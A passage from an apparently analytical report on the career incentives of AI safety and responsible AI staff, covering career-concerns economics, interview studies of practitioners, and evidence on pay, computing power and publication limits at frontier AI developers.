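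Kaarbøe and Olsen also compare two employees who share both tasks with two who specialize. If an employer could reward effort directly, sharing would be better, because the first hours on any task are the least tiring. When career incentives matter, specialists have a stronger reason to do the unmeasured task well, because outsiders have fewer other results to judge them by. The table shows the same effect in the gap between $2,000 and $480. Specialization isn't always better, because career incentives can be too strong, and sharing the tasks then helps by weakening them.

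Specialization also raises incentives in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998), which studies officials in government agencies. The paper finds that officials' incentives are weaker when they pursue several missions, and weaker still when outsiders aren't sure which missions an agency is really pursuing. The weighting formula shows how having several missions can weaken incentives. Suppose that how tired an employee gets depends only on total hours worked. On a single task with precision 4, an extra unit of effort raises the next wage by 0.80. If the employee has two such tasks, an extra unit on either raises it by only 4/9, or 0.44, so total effort falls.

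A safety team's mission is often unclear. Outsiders may not know whether the company expects the team to publish research, help products launch on time or stop dangerous ones. If the team produces few papers, they can't tell whether its members lack talent or spent the year on other work. Professional standards might help, since Dewatripont and colleagues argue that professionalization gives an agency a sense of mission. They also argue that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy.

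Kaarbøe and Olsen discuss a result by Dewatripont and colleagues in which an agency should receive a fixed budget, with no performance pay. They object that the result depends on efforts being perfect substitutes and career incentives being equal across the tasks that no contract can cover. Under less extreme assumptions, they think an employer can typically pay some bonus without losing work on the other tasks.

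### Doing badly in order to be promoted

Employees may also underperform on purpose, which DeVaro and Gürtler (2020) call strategic shirking. Their paper, *Strategic shirking in competitive labor markets*, gives the example of a police officer so good at catching suspects that the force keeps them on the street and never makes them a chief. The officer might do better to catch fewer suspects and work harder on leadership and public speaking.

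It arises because an employer wants to promote the person who gains most in value from moving up, who may not be the person who does the current job best. In their model, two tasks matter in both the junior and the senior job, but to different degrees, and rival companies bid for staff. They reach four main results:

1. Strategic shirking in jobs with several tasks requires the current employer to learn more about workers than rivals do, on at least one task. This condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee that anyone will shirk.
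2. When rivals learn more about one task, effort on the other task increases. Effort on the task they now see better may rise or fall.
3. Strategic shirking doesn't occur in jobs with a single task.
4. A promotion tells rivals something about a worker's ability even if they can already see one of the tasks, so long as the current employer knows more about the other.

Rivals can often see a safety researcher's papers but not the advice the researcher gave before a launch. Someone who is unusually good at finding flaws in models might expect to be kept on that work indefinitely, and so turn to running meetings instead. This strategic shirking would be hard to prove because it looks much like being tired of the job.

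The second result conflicts with the filter and server example, in which clearer results on the hidden task raised effort on that task and lowered it on the other. They conflict partly because the two models change different things. In the example, results become clearer to everyone, while in DeVaro and Gürtler's model, rival employers see what the current employer already knew. This also changes how much pay rises with a promotion, and so how much a worker gains by shirking to get one. A company that wants to improve safety reviews would need to decide whether to keep the findings internal, and that choice could change the effects on effort.

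### What rivals can see

An employer that knows more than its rivals about a worker's value may want to keep that advantage. *Motivating Employees Through Career Paths* (Bar-Isaac and Levy, 2019) describes a 1987 argument by Paul Milgrom and Sharon Oster, known as the invisibility hypothesis, that companies may deny some workers promotion to keep them invisible to rivals, and so pay them less. Suppose a security engineer is worth $400,000 a year but rivals, who have seen none of the work, would offer $250,000. The employer can keep the engineer for a little over $250,000. A senior title could attract bids of $350,000, so the promotion might cost the employer $100,000 a year even if the engineer's work doesn't change.

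The invisibility hypothesis and strategic shirking could both explain why excellent hidden work doesn't lead to promotion, but they predict different behaviour. Under the invisibility hypothesis, the employer wants to hide good people, so doing worse on the hidden task won't help them get promoted. Strategic shirking, or deliberately doing worse on that task, might help if the employer only wants to keep them where they are most useful.

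In Bar-Isaac and Levy's model, employers can also hold workers back by assigning them routine tasks instead of risky ones that reveal talent. Employers also choose how likely rivals are to see the results. A worker's effort on a risky task is proportional to the chance that rivals can see the result and bid for the worker. But if rivals' bids will eliminate the company's gain from discovering a worker's talent, the company has less reason to assign a revealing task. When performance is a poor guide to talent, as it is in much safety work, moderate visibility can therefore be better than high visibility. Some companies may still promise high visibility because it helps them attract and keep the most talented people.

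Visibility also depends on how much influence a person has. In *Power in the Firm and Managerial Career Concerns* (Ortega, 2003), two managers contribute to a single company result, and the market gives that result more weight when judging the more powerful manager. Suppose a launch lead has 80% of the influence over a product and a safety adviser has 20%. If their abilities have a variance of 1 and luck has a variance of 0.25, Ortega's formula gives weights of 0.69 for the lead and 0.04 for the adviser. With equal influence, each would have 0.33. Giving safety staff more influence over launches should therefore make them both work harder and become better known. However, Ortega assumes that the company knows no more about its managers than anyone else does.

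Blatter and Niedermayer (2010), in *Career Concerns and Career Choice*, reach the opposite conclusion about visibility and effort. In their model, workers choose between jobs after receiving a private hint about their own talent. In a visible job, every employer sees how the worker did. In a less visible one, rivals find out only some of the time. When they don't, only the current employer knows how the worker did, and it can keep a talented worker at low pay. Employers compete away this profit by offering higher starting pay, but they base the extra pay on the average worker. Workers who are confident in their talent don't want to be paid as average, so they will give something up to work where every employer can see their results.

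Employers already infer from these staff's choice of job that they are probably good. A later failure then looks like bad luck, so the staff have less reason to avoid it.

A numerical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people who choose visible jobs have a 95% chance of being talented and those who choose less visible jobs have a 50% chance. Talented people succeed 70% of the time if they make an effort and 40% of the time if they don't. Untalented people never succeed, and 70% of them fail so badly that their lack of talent is obvious. Rivals see the results of the less visible job half the time. In equilibrium, only people in the less visible job make an effort.

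- In the visible job, a success proves talent, and after an ordinary failure employers still put the chance of talent at 97%. If a talented worker's future output is worth $1 million, effort raises expected future pay by only about $7,300.
- In the less visible job, an ordinary failure leaves the chance of talent at 50%. Effort raises expected future pay by $37,500, even though rivals see only half the results.

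If effort costs the worker $20,000, people in the less visible job will make the effort and people in the visible job won't. Confident workers stay in the visible job and less confident workers stay in the other if the visible job produces between about $160,000 and $310,000 less in the first period. If the loss were smaller, less confident workers would want the visible job too, and if it were larger, confident workers would leave it.

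Blatter and Niedermayer show the reversal only for particular numbers, and it requires workers to know a good deal about their own talent. If that knowledge is vague, or workers give up nothing to enter the visible job, Ortega's prediction is more likely to hold. Even without a full reversal, people's choice of job should weaken the link between visibility and effort. A comparison of published safety researchers with security engineers would therefore mix the effect of visibility with the confidence of the people who sought it.

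### Predictions for safety staff

Several of these models predict that safety staff will lose out:

- Staff who take on visible work should do less hidden work, even when they have time for both. The effect should be strongest where the two compete for the same hours.
- A bonus for product results or evaluation scores should reduce unmeasured safety work among people who do both, and have little effect on people who do only safety work.
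- Very good flaw-finders should become managers less often than slightly weaker colleagues with better leadership results, mainly at companies whose rivals can't see the flaw-finding. Strategic shirking would also lead ambitious staff to cut back on it before promotion rounds.
- If employers are hiding good people, staff whose work rivals can't see should wait longer for promotion than equally able colleagues. Their outside offers should jump when the work becomes public.
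- Advisers with little influence over a launch should get little credit when it goes well, however good their advice.

Other predictions favour safety staff, or at least some of them:

- Specialists in hidden work should do it better than colleagues who combine it with visible work, and good results should help their careers more. Teams with one clear mission should also do better than teams with several.
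- Less visible jobs should offer higher starting pay for people of the same apparent ability, because employers expect to profit from what they learn. Pay in visible jobs should catch up later for those who succeed.
- Employers should invest more in training staff whose talent rivals can't easily see, since those staff are less likely to leave with the benefit. Blatter and Niedermayer add that the advantage may disappear if visible jobs attract enough talented people.
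- Companies that promise visibility should attract safety staff with stronger reputations, and offer them better pay and more revealing work.
- Better review of hidden work should raise both the effort that staff put into it and the reward they get for it. If rivals also see the findings, DeVaro and Gürtler's model allows effort on that work to fall.

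## Responsible AI staff at technology companies

Testing these predictions properly would require personnel records that companies keep private. The next best method is to ask people about their work, and researchers have done this extensively with responsible AI staff at technology companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, reviews 161 such studies. The team looked for peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to August 2025 based on interviews, surveys or other studies of people who work on AI in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and then followed citations in both directions until they found no new papers.

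About two-thirds of the papers in the review used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two used controlled experiments. Its evidence is therefore mostly what practitioners have told researchers. Many of those practitioners do responsible AI work alongside another job.

### Low priority but more formal roles

More than 120 of the papers, about three-quarters, mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. According to Deng and colleagues, the teams are understaffed and often have to work within product teams' deadlines and budgets. Leaders frequently push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Jobs for designers and policy specialists, where they exist, can be insecure. In some studies, practitioners said that many of their colleagues avoided responsible AI and chose projects with more resources. The multitasking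 problem could explain this pattern, but so could frustration with underfunded work.

The figure of 120 is the number of papers that mention the problem. It doesn't measure how many companies have the problem or how badly, since a paper could mention it based on a few remarks. The papers may not be fully independent either, because researchers in a small field read one another's work and may ask about problems that came up in earlier interviews. Deng and all eight co-authors had published papers that qualified for the review.

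The review also describes an opposite trend, toward formal roles and procedures. Earlier studies mostly found individuals improvising. Some developers came across bias by chance, and others began an informal assessment after a chat at the water cooler. Since 2023, more studies have described dedicated posts, such as responsible AI engineers, designers and policy analysts, and established procedures for testing whether a system treats groups of people fairly. The researcher Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

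Some companies have also begun to reward staff for documenting AI systems, which is one part of the work. Early studies found that staff who documented a system's data, design and testing mostly did so on their own initiative and for little reward. More recently, good documentation has become a key performance indicator (a target on which a company judges an employee) for some practitioners. Deng and colleagues cite only two studies for this, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

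Documentation is a sensible place for companies to start, because a manager can easily check that a document exists and is up to date, and can show it to a committee. But an employee can write a complete document about a careless test, and practitioners in several studies worried that their work was turning into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues compare this with the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on personnel departments. Companies responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up formal procedures, which courts accepted as signs of good faith even where practices had not changed. If the same happens with AI, an employee could earn good ratings for writing documents while nobody spends much time looking for the harms those documents are supposed to record.

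The two trends can coexist, since a company can create a post, set targets for it and still overrule the person who holds it to meet every launch date. A formal post helps when performance is assessed, because the manager has a job description to rate the work against. The review has no figures on whether the ratings are as good as those of product engineers.

### Volunteers in 2019

Before companies created responsible AI posts, many people did this work without having it in their job descriptions. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organizations about their work on responsible AI for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). They included lawyers, engineers, product managers and personnel specialists. Eleven volunteered for the work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone.

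One interviewee, whose team relied on volunteers, said many of them had trouble working out how to present this work in their performance evaluations. A scale like GitLab's, which gives 60% of the weight to job responsibilities, leaves little weight for work outside the job. Volunteering also left the volunteers less time for the tasks their managers would certainly count.

In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Rakova and colleagues write that these volunteers sometimes put their own careers at risk, and that the company in effect left individuals to bear the burden of finding its problems. Some employees may have benefited later. Of the 15 interviewees with official responsible AI roles, seven had moved from other jobs in the same organization and eight had come from outside. The study doesn't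 say how many of the seven had started as volunteers.

Most interviewees said one of their biggest problems was that no measure captured what their work achieved. Product teams tracked clicks, new users and churn (the share of customers who leave). Staff who worked inside those teams had to express their own results in the same terms, even where the terms didn't fit. Some thought misleading measures did more damage than missing ones. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on an estimate of harm that never happened.

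Better measures alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Interviewees also described several habits of the organizations themselves:

- Product teams planned over short periods, so they ignored measures of long-term effects.
- Engineering teams often lacked the skills for qualitative work, such as talking to the people whom a system affects, and gave it low priority.
- Some organizations rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not the problem needed one. An employee who recommended a simple fix would have had less to show for it.
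- Privacy rules could prevent researchers from publishing work that used real product data.

The last of these can pull a researcher away from the company's own products. One interviewee thought it might discourage researchers from investigating real problems, because they would get no recognition for the results.

A few organizations had found ways to reward the work. They gave credit for teaching colleagues about responsible AI and for taking risks for the public good, and they investigated possible problems internally. They still couldn't measure the harm they had avoided. They rewarded things that a manager could observe and had reason to think useful, which may be the best an employer can do when results come late or never.

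Some interviewees had left their organizations by October 2020, when Rakova and colleagues submitted the paper. A few had described stress related to the work, but people change jobs for many reasons and the study doesn't compare their departures with anyone else's.

### Launches, reorganizations and personal risk

By 2022, more companies had specialist teams, but the teams had little authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI staff. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly and willing to help unless helping threatened a launch date. A former engineer and ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

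Product teams often asked for advice late, after they had trained a model and shortly before they planned to release it. This is bad for the product and probably also for the adviser's reputation. When an adviser spots a flaw a week before launch, everyone on the team sees the delay, whereas the same advice at the design stage would have led the team to change direction and never build the flawed version. The adviser has little control over when the team asks.

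Companies also steered staff with "North Star" metrics, their main measures of success, such as revenue or monthly users. Ali and colleagues conclude that employees were likely evaluated on these metrics rather than on ethics goals, and that promotions therefore depended on meeting launch dates and improving the metrics. They inferred this from interviews and did not examine promotion decisions. One interviewee, whom they call Dave, was advised early on that everything would change if he could get the chief executive to make fairness or ethics a North Star metric.

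The standard of proof could be high. A doctoral student, referred to as James, interned at a company that made its money from user engagement, where his job was to measure the benefits of slowing down some activity on the platform. To persuade the company, he would have had to show that it would lose more money by leaving the activity alone than by slowing it down. He said he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The company already collected figures that would show the effect on engagement, but the harm lay in the future and the company's data systems were not built to trace it.

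When responsible AI staff offered engineers a toolkit for measuring fairness, some engineers asked whether they needed a score of 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer. This is awkward for the engineers, who want to finish, and for the responsible AI staff, who can't report at the end of the year that the model passed.

Frequent reorganizations made things worse. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out which projects colleagues had already tried. Other staff lost contacts in product teams they had spent a long time building. A reorganization can also erase an employee's reputation, though Ali and colleagues don't discuss this effect. In the earlier example of a job with noisy results, the employer's estimate of ability is typically still off by about $7,600 after three years. A new manager who doesn't know those results starts again with an error of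 about $10,000. An employee with published papers loses less, because the new manager can read them. Reorganizations were stressful for product teams too, but they should do the most harm where only the old manager knew how good the work was.

Several interviewees spoke of risks to their own careers. One said it was risky to be very loud about slowing things down, because the company's process had no place for it. Dave, an interviewee who had started the ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem around a launch and have to report it, with nothing to protect him. Interviewees thought that people from marginalized backgrounds ran greater risks, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. The study records how people saw these risks and why they worried, but not how often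 people were denied a promotion or lost a job for objecting.

Many people inside the companies may not have known that the teams existed. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to generalize from, but a team that product managers haven't heard of will have trouble collecting the favourable comments that performance reviews depend on.

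### How staff try to get the work recognized

*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) examines what had led companies to take responsible AI more seriously in the past, rather than what had held them back. It draws on interviews in 2023 with 16 people from 13 companies who had some insight into how their company set its priorities.

Fear of bad publicity came up in every interview, and six participants said it helped to have a list of other companies' failures ready. Each failure is a concrete example of harm that the employee's own company has so far avoided. Participants also recommended combining a number with a story about a real user. They usually found the story easier, and seven of the 16 said they needed better ways to measure their work. One team prepared its measurements in advance so that product teams would never have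 to wait for them.

Staff also changed the way they talked. Kate, another interviewee in the study by Ali and colleagues, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help them make a better product. This probably gets more work done, but she could lose some of the credit. If a team fixes a biased model and everyone describes the result as a product improvement, it may appear in the product manager's self-assessment and not in hers. Practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed thought that arguments from profit tended to produce superficial compliance.

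In the study by Wang and colleagues, one company was working on responsible AI but did not talk about it publicly for fear of criticism, so its staff would have found it hard to build a reputation outside the company. One participant pointed out that a company often has only one responsible AI team. An engineer who doesn't get on with a manager can usually move to another team, but a responsible AI specialist may have to leave the company. Someone in both situations would have no other manager to turn to and little to show another employer.

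Some evidence also suggests outside demand for these staff. Seven participants said that news of companies mistreating or disbanding their responsible AI teams had encouraged other companies to set themselves apart. One thought that responsible AI was a good field for smaller companies to compete in, because they couldn't match the largest companies on generative AI. This gives some support to the idea that safety staff earn a premium, although a company that wants to look responsible doesn't necessarily pay its specialists well.

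Wang and colleagues also write that responsible AI work is often voluntary and doesn't help people's careers. They cite two earlier papers for this, including the study by Ali and colleagues, so the claim isn't a separate finding.

### Product managers and their incentives

Responsible AI staff in these studies often depended on product managers, who decide what a team works on and when a product is ready. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs, mostly in the United States and Britain. Few of these people would count as safety staff, and some only used chatbots or similar tools in their own work. But their incentives help determine what safety staff can achieve.

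One interviewee said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff". He saw a danger in everyone releasing unaudited AI products, but also in blocking releases without telling people how to proceed. In the survey, 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as a challenge in using generative AI responsibly. Respondents could choose several answers, and three others were more common: a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like (77%), a lack of resources or tools (46%), and a lack of training (39%).

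The lack of clarity may matter more for careers than the lack of incentives. A company has to define responsible behaviour before it can reward it, and most respondents couldn't tell what counted as responsible behaviour. If the company added a bonus without defining the behaviour, managers would have to tie the bonus to something they could define, such as completed training or finished documents.

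The survey also asked which of eight responsible practices people had adopted. Protecting data privacy was the most common, at 47%, and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave, was the least common, at 14%. Smith and colleagues then ran a regression for each practice to see whether people who reported certain conditions at their company were more likely to have adopted it. The regressions controlled for company size and industry.

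| Condition at the company | Lowest odds ratio across the eight practices | Highest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 (protecting data privacy) | 7.06 (taking responsible AI training) |
| Policy on generative AI | 2.20 (auditing AI tools) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |
| Clear incentives | 1.55 (not statistically significant) | 4.14 |

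These figures are odds ratios, which compare the odds of something in two groups. The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Smith and colleagues say that some practices are up to fourteen times more likely, but the largest figure, 14.44, is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. For example, if 5% of people at companies without a policy do adversarial testing, their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, which is a chance of 43%. Adversarial testing would then be about nine times as common at companies with a policy.

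The gap between an odds ratio and the ratio of the percentages is larger for common practices. If 40% of people at companies without principles protect data privacy, an odds ratio of 1.83 corresponds to 55% at companies with them, which is less than 1.4 times as many.

The largest figure is also uncertain, since only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any adversarial testing. None of the figures shows that a policy or a bonus would change what people do. A company that cares about risk may adopt a policy and also hire people who would test its systems anyway, or staff may start testing first and write the policy afterwards. Each respondent also reported both the conditions and the practices. People who pay attention to responsible AI may be more likely to know about their company's principles, and someone who has just taken the company's training has probably heard about them there.

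Clear incentives had a statistically significant association with six of the eight practices. The exceptions were protecting data privacy and being open about data and models, for instance by documenting them. Smith and colleagues conclude that people can adopt practices that take few resources on their own, but need incentives and wider support for those that take more, such as audits and tests for bias. The statistics support this only weakly, because the odds ratio was 1.55 for each exception and 1.87 for the smallest significant association, and a sample of 303 is too small to distinguish reliably between them. The conclusion is still plausible, and it fits the finding that volunteers struggled to get credit.

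Product managers and responsible AI staff also disagreed about who was in charge. Responsible AI staff often thought product managers made the decisions, but the product managers told Smith and colleagues that they upheld standards set by senior leaders. Some product managers assumed that another team had already checked the product, and one said he trusted that his colleagues had approved it. If everyone thinks someone else is responsible for a safe launch, no one can easily claim credit for it.

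### The limits of interview evidence

The four studies reached very different people, and none of them drew a random sample.

| Study | Participants | How the researchers found them | Formal responsible AI roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 interviewees | Convenience sample and referrals | 15 |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 interviewees | Direct messages to over 150 people, and referrals | Most, at some point |
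| Wang and colleagues | 16 interviewees | Personal networks, social media and referrals | Not stated |
| Smith and colleagues | 25 interviewees and 303 survey respondents | A call that a large technology company sent out, and referrals; a paid online panel for the survey | Not required |

People chose whether to take part, which could make conditions look worse or better than they are. Those with a grievance may be keen to talk. But many of the people Ali and colleagues approached refused because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy, and some of them may have had the worst experiences. The people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had been with their organizations for almost five and a half years on average, so the sample probably includes few who gave up early or lost their jobs. Ali and colleagues also told participants that they were interested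 in barriers and challenges, which invites people to describe them.

None of the four studies compares the promotion rates, ratings or pay of responsible AI staff with those of other employees, so complaints about promotion are hard to interpret. Suppose a company promotes 20% of its responsible AI staff and 20% of its product engineers each year. Of the 80% of responsible AI staff who miss out, many will sincerely blame how the company measures their work. Interviews with them could sound just like interviews at a company that promotes 10% of its responsible AI staff and 20% of its engineers. Product engineers who spend a year on maintenance might have similar complaints.

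Interviews are better at showing how a reward system fails than how often it fails. In 2019, 2022 and 2023, different researchers heard from staff who could not express their results in the terms their companies used. Examples include the volunteer filling in a self-assessment and the intern who couldn't put a price on future harm. These accounts make it likely that performance reviews miss some valuable work, but they don't show whether the people who did it received lower pay or slower promotion than equally able colleagues, since managers might have rewarded them in other ways. Adding the studies by Rakova and Ali to the total of more than 120 papers could count them twice, because both are already among the 161 that Deng and colleagues reviewed.

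### How far this applies to frontier developers

Most of the reviewed studies looked at older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict or classify, rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to the development of the largest models, and they name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies researchers should study.

The measurement problem probably carries over and may be worse. A system that approves or rejects loans produces a few kinds of output that a team can compare across groups, whereas a chatbot can produce almost any text. Several recent studies found that practitioners struggled to say what a fair output would be or which groups it might affect. It is harder still to tell whether a model would deceive its users.

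Safety staff at frontier developers may not have the same low standing. Ali and colleagues interviewed staff who were trying to persuade product teams to care about something outside the company's main business. Frontier developers describe safety as part of their purpose, and some of their safety researchers have published research or improved products. Evidence on rewards at frontier developers is a better guide to these researchers' incentives than interviews with volunteers in 2019.

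The interviews are probably more relevant to people who review launches, advise product teams or maintain safeguards at frontier developers. Like responsible AI staff elsewhere, they depend on colleagues with deadlines, and much of their best work can't be seen from outside the company. Their employers' stated commitment to safety may give them more support, although many of the companies in these studies had also published principles, and their staff still found that launches took priority.

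## Pay, computing resources and publication at frontier AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta don't appear to publish ratings or promotion rates by team. Meta's rating bands cover its staff in general, and the OpenAI executive who described how the company promotes people runs product engineering. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether safety staff at these companies get lower ratings than other technical staff, wait longer for promotion or have fewer senior posts to compete for. There is more public evidence about pay, computing power and permission to publish, though much of it comes from single cases.

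### A $555,000 job

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a base salary of up to $555,000 a year. The job includes ensuring that the company develops and deploys AI safely and prepares for the risks. Chief executive Sam Altman announced in February 2026 that the post had gone to Dylan Scandinaro, previously listed as a member of a safety team at Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*).

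OpenAI was evidently willing to pay a lot for one senior safety job, but this is a poor guide to what the rest of its safety staff earn. The advertisement gave the top of a range, which may not be Scandinaro's salary. The company also hired from a rival, so the figure reflects the price of attracting an outsider. An equally good internal candidate whose record was known to only a few colleagues might have had a harder time getting the job, though nobody outside the company knows who else applied.

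Scandinaro's former employer may have helped. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by Tang credits Anthropic's work on guardrails with persuading businesses to adopt its products. Recruiters can't read a candidate's internal memos, but they can see where the candidate worked, so a company's reputation for safety could raise outside offers for everyone on its safety teams. Mediocre team members would also receive this premium for safety work.

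A better test would compare the pay of safety researchers with that of capability researchers, who try to make models more powerful, at the same company and level. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Job advertisements could supply the salaries, but they rarely show how much equity a job includes, and equity can be worth more than the salary. Microsoft reportedly offered top AI engineers more than $400,000 a year plus nearly $2 million in stock for joining (TechRepublic, August 2025). If that stock vests evenly over four years, it adds almost $500,000 a year. A safety job and a capability job advertised at the same salary could therefore differ in total pay by hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

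Job advertisements also leave out later pay rises and equity grants, which depend on performance reviews. A penalty for work that is hard to observe would mostly appear in those rises and grants, so it could exist even if starting pay were equal.

Anthropic's approach to pay might reduce the penalty for doing work that is hard to observe. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's largest offers. He argued that an employee whom Meta happens to pick out shouldn't earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. Under this policy, fame outside the company does less to raise an employee's pay, which should help people who can't publish their work. But managers still have to decide who is equally skilled, which is as hard at Anthropic as at any other company.

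Staff retention and moves between companies are limited evidence of how well each company rewards safety staff. TechRepublic cites research by SignalFire, which found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. These figures cover staff in general, and SignalFire expected some imbalance because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up. Safety staff might also accept lower pay at Anthropic because of its mission, so moves there don't show that it rewards them better.

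Safety researchers can also leave for non-profits. METR, which evaluates frontier models, says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs". This gives researchers some bargaining power over salary, but a non-profit has no shares to offer, so anyone with a large equity grant could still lose a lot by moving.

### Promises of computing power

Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments, and they have to compete for it with colleagues who train new models. In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

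Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and was finding it increasingly hard to do its research. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Leike claimed that the company had broken its promise, and in August Altman reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

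Altman's pledge differs from the 2023 promise. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 1,000 units a few years later. The 2023 promise would amount to 20 units, or 2% of the later total. Altman's pledge would amount to 200 units, but safety work anywhere in the company could count towards it. Training a model on better human feedback is safety work that also improves the product, so OpenAI could keep this pledge and still give very little to a team that studies deception. The company doesn't appear to have published figures that would show whether it kept either commitment.

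A shortage of computing power can damage a researcher's reputation as well as the research. Suppose a researcher plans to average a result over 16 training runs but gets enough computing power for only four. If all the noise comes from differences between runs, the precision of the result falls by three-quarters. In the earlier example of a job with clear results, precision would fall from 4 to 1 and the weight on a first-year result from 0.80 to 0.50. Beating expectations by $10,000 would then raise the next wage by $5,000 instead of $8,000. A manager who knows about the shortage can allow for it, but another employer may not know about it and may find the paper unconvincing.

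Some employees of frontier developers report having little more access to their employer's models than academics do, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

OpenAI broke up another group, the AGI readiness team, when its leader Miles Brundage left in October 2024. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). In January 2026, Brundage launched AVERI, an organization that promotes audits of AI developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors, so he had clearly kept a reputation outside OpenAI. Less prominent members of a dissolved team risk losing their reputations, as staff do in other reorganizations. However, OpenAI continued to recruit for specialist safety jobs, including a head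 of preparedness.

Former employees could say more about how these teams fared in reviews, but OpenAI once gave them strong reasons not to. The Decoder reports that, according to Altman, the company removed clauses in May 2024 that had required employees to remain silent and had allowed it to revoke stock options it had already granted. An employee with most of their wealth in those options would have taken a large risk by describing an unfair rating, so the scarcity of such accounts from before then is weak evidence that reviews were fair.

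### Who decides what outsiders see

Researchers show other employers what they can do mainly by publishing. Starting around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened limits on what staff could publish and post online as they turned to commercial products, according to Transformer. A former OpenAI employee, who asked to remain anonymous for fear of professional retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. The former employee said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than its rigour.

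The former employee said the process also affected which projects people chose, because they didn't want to spend a lot of time on work they might never be able to publish. To see how strong this effect could be, suppose half of researchers are talented and outsiders see only whether a paper appears. In a given year, a talented researcher has an 80% chance of a publishable result and an average researcher has a 40% chance.

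| | No review | Review blocks half of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of talent if a paper appears | 67% | 67% |
| Chance of talent if no paper appears | 25% | 43% |
| Expected gain in reputation from a publishable result | 42 points | 12 points |

Review makes an empty publication list less damaging, since outsiders know that the company may have blocked a paper. But it cuts the reward for getting a result by more than two-thirds, because the researcher has only half the chance of publishing and gains less from each published paper. If another topic always gets through review, an ambitious researcher has a good reason to switch to it, even if it is less useful. The example assumes that outsiders know how strict the review is. If they don't, they will judge researchers whose papers were blocked more harshly.

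The review may be stricter for safety research. A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a "much, much lower bar" than discussion of its downsides. If so, staff who study dangers will find it harder to build a publication record than colleagues who study benefits. This evidence comes from one or two people at one company, and there are no figures on how many papers OpenAI blocks. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, remembers being relatively well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspects this would be different now.

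Withholding research protects secrets, and it may also save a company money, since under the invisibility hypothesis rivals won't bid for employees whose talent they can't see. The former employee's account suggests that the company was concerned about its image, and doesn't mention keeping staff.

### The topics that reach the public

The mapping study by Delaney and colleagues shows which topics had public papers by July 2024. After human feedback and mechanistic interpretability, the largest categories were robustness (making models behave well in unusual situations), with 10 papers, and evaluations for dangerous capabilities, with nine. Five smaller categories had 11 papers in total. There were no papers on making interactions between AI systems safe, or on controlling models that may be working against their developers.

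Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern partly by what a company gains from each kind of research. The research may improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a chatbot less likely to embarrass the company by insulting a user. Debate, a method in which two AI systems criticize each other's arguments in front of a human judge, was too early in its development to help with existing products.

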